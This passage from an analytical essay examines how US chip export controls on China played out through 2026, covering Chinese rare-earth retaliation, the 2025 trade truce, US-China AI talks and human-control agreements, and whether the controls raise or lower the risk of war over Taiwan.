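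The resemblance shows that Chinese officials had studied American export controls, but they could have learned the method from the Huawei restrictions of 2020. China also wanted such powers before the October rules. In April 2020 Xi Jinping told a party commission that "we must tighten international production chains' dependence on China", so that China could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies, as CSIS notes. China's export control law took effect that December, and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) dates China's law against foreign sanctions to June 2021. The October 2022 rules may have hastened China's use of these powers, but they can't have been why China created them.

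### The truce and what it cost Washington

Trump responded to the October 2025 rules by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff, then agreed to a truce with Xi in South Korea at the end of the month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. This was an overstatement, since China suspended the October expansion for a year but kept the April licensing requirements. In return, the United States kept its higher tariffs suspended and delayed the blacklist rule on affiliates, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

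China had therefore used a supply chokepoint to get an American export control suspended, which three years of complaints, lawsuits and action against one chipmaker had not done. The suspended rule was separate from the October 2022 controls, which stayed in force. But the threat of Chinese retaliation continued to affect American policy. In December 2026 Rhodium Group listed concern about it among the reasons Washington would probably not commit fully to strict chip controls.

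China's use of its rare earths as leverage harms the United States, but it is difficult to say how much of that harm is due to the chip controls. Without the controls, China would still have had its rare earths, and a tariff war would still have given it a reason to use them.

Chinese rare-earth controls may also backfire in the way critics expected American chip controls to. In July 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials. In January 2026 the US government took a 10 percent stake in USA Rare Earth as part of a $1.6 billion investment, according to Kok. The company plans to open a mine in Texas in 2028. These steps show that the United States is making more of an effort, but its dependence on China has not yet fallen much.

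During 2026 China expanded its legal powers to retaliate but used them sparingly. In April it issued regulations on supply-chain security and on foreign laws that reach into China, and on 2 May its commerce ministry issued its first formal order blocking American measures, according to the law firm Fangda Partners. In June China barred exporters from sending goods with military uses to 10 American companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and barred anyone abroad from passing such Chinese goods on to them. It also banned its government agencies from buying from 46 American firms. Much of this was symbolic. American law already stopped several of those firms from selling weapons to China, and a researcher quoted by Kok thought the 10 companies relied little on Chinese supplies.

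When the United States restricted remote access to AI chips on 16 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension of the wider rare-earth rules also runs only until January, so China can bring the restrictions back soon if the truce fails. American officials had already complained in September that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

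### Did talks on AI suffer?

The chip rules do not appear to have wrecked cooperation between the two countries. Five weeks after the United States issued them in October 2022, Biden and Xi met in Indonesia and agreed to resume the climate talks that China had suspended over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A Chinese balloon's flight over the United States then set diplomacy back for several months. In July 2024 China halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. It is hard to find a comparable case in which Beijing broke off talks over chips.

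Talks on AI began while the controls were in force and growing stricter. In November 2023 China sent a vice minister to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed the summit's declaration, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. China did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed there to work together on testing new models. Two weeks later Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold government talks on AI.

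Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the dispute over chips came up. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office. China had already made the same complaint in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi announced in October 2023, one day after Washington tightened its chip rules. In it, China opposed "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

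The controls strained the talks but did not prevent all agreement. In 2024 each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and China now joined them. Neither government had to give anything up, since neither was proposing to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the statement included no way to verify compliance.

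The 2026 agreements are somewhat broader. In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also planned a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

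Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond nuclear weapons, but it leaves open what counts as "major" and how much a human has to do. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

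The timing of the Shenzhen meeting is good evidence against the claim that chip controls make such agreements impossible. Washington issued its remote-access rule three days before the meeting, and China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", but Trump and Xi still met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and hugging briefly, with the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

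None of these agreements limits how large a model either country may train or lets either country count the other's chips. People who hoped for compute governance between the two countries wanted such commitments, and mistrust over export controls may well have made them harder to reach. But governments rarely let others inspect their most valuable technology even when relations are good, so the lack of such an agreement is weak evidence that the controls prevented one.

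Geoffrey Miller also feared, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that China would see the rules as the start of an AI arms race. Both countries have since raced to develop AI, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rules came out. Its success gave companies and governments everywhere a much more obvious reason to invest in AI, and no one can neatly separate its influence from that of the controls.

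Some people think chip controls could make the AI race safer. Rhodium Group describes the view of Anthropic and many tech hawks that the United States can safely slow its most advanced AI work only if China slows down too. They worry most about AI systems that build their own successors without human help. On this view, controls can partly substitute for a treaty, because they hold China back while the United States becomes more careful. But the controls provide this safety only if American companies slow down instead of using their lead to go faster.

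### Three ways the controls could affect a war over Taiwan

A simplified way to describe Beijing's choice is:

expected gain from war = chance of winning × value of winning − cost of war

The chip controls could affect the risk of war in more than one way. The forum writers who feared a war in 2022 focused on how much China would lose by fighting. They argued that the destruction of TSMC's factories would hurt China less once it could not buy their best chips.

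The argument is sound, but chips are only part of the cost of a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that such a war would cut China's output by 16.7 percent in the first year and America's by 6.7 percent. A leader in Beijing comparing the two countries' losses would still expect China's to be much larger.

TSMC's sales also suggest that the October rules changed China's dependence less than the earlier restrictions on Huawei did. Customers in China provided 20 percent of the company's revenue in 2019 and 10 percent in 2021, after the United States cut off Huawei. The share was 11 percent in both 2022 and 2024. The chips that Chinese AI companies could no longer buy matter more than their small share of sales implies, but China still had a large trade with TSMC to protect.

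Evers (2024) warned in *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War With China* that tighter controls might, in the worst case, push Beijing to invade Taiwan and seize TSMC. In this scenario China fights because it hopes to capture the factories intact, which fits poorly with the argument that it would fight because it can bear to lose them.

Capturing TSMC's factories would probably gain China little. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML would stop sending parts and engineers, and many of TSMC's staff might flee or refuse to work. The chip rules also put less pressure on China's military than the American oil embargo of 1941 put on Japan's, though people who worry about a seizure sometimes compare the two. After the embargo, Japan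 attacked Pearl Harbor and took the oil fields of South-East Asia. A navy without oil stops within months, whereas China's forces run mostly on older chips that China makes itself. Captured oil wells can also soon produce again, which TSMC's factories probably could not.

The main argument that the controls reduce the danger of war is that they lower China's chance of winning. If advanced chips improve weapons design, intelligence and planning, China will be weaker with fewer of them than it would otherwise have been, and may be less willing to attack. In 2022, Stephen Clare also raised the possibility that the controls might postpone the dangerous years in which one great power overtakes another.

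Postponing those years helps only if something improves in the meantime, such as Taiwan's defences or relations between the two governments. Delay can also make an attack more tempting, because a government that thinks it has begun to fall behind for good may prefer to fight sooner, while one that expects its chance of winning to rise can wait. The effect depends on what Chinese leaders believe about the future, which outsiders can barely observe. Huawei's progress and China's success with rare earths have probably made them less afraid of permanent decline.

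China has not invaded Taiwan in the four years since the rules, but this settles very little. Suppose the yearly chance of an invasion was 1 percent without the rules and that the rules might have doubled it to 2 percent:

chance of four peaceful years at 1 percent = 0.99⁴ ≈ 96 percent

chance of four peaceful years at 2 percent = 0.98⁴ ≈ 92 percent

Peace was very likely whether or not the controls raised the risk of war. Someone who started with even odds that the controls had doubled that risk or left it unchanged should now put the chance of a doubling at about 49 percent. It would take more than a century of peace to bring that down to 25 percent.

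China's military exercises are a little more informative, because there have been several. China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit, in April 2023 after Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor as House speaker, in May 2024 after a new Taiwanese president was inaugurated, and in October 2024 after he gave a speech on Taiwan's national day. None of them was a response to a chip rule. American officials had also warned in 2021, before the October rules, that China might try to take Taiwan by 2027. The actions of Taiwan's leaders and Washington's treatment of them appear to affect the timing of Chinese threats far more than export controls do. It is still unclear whether the controls would affect a decision to go to war.
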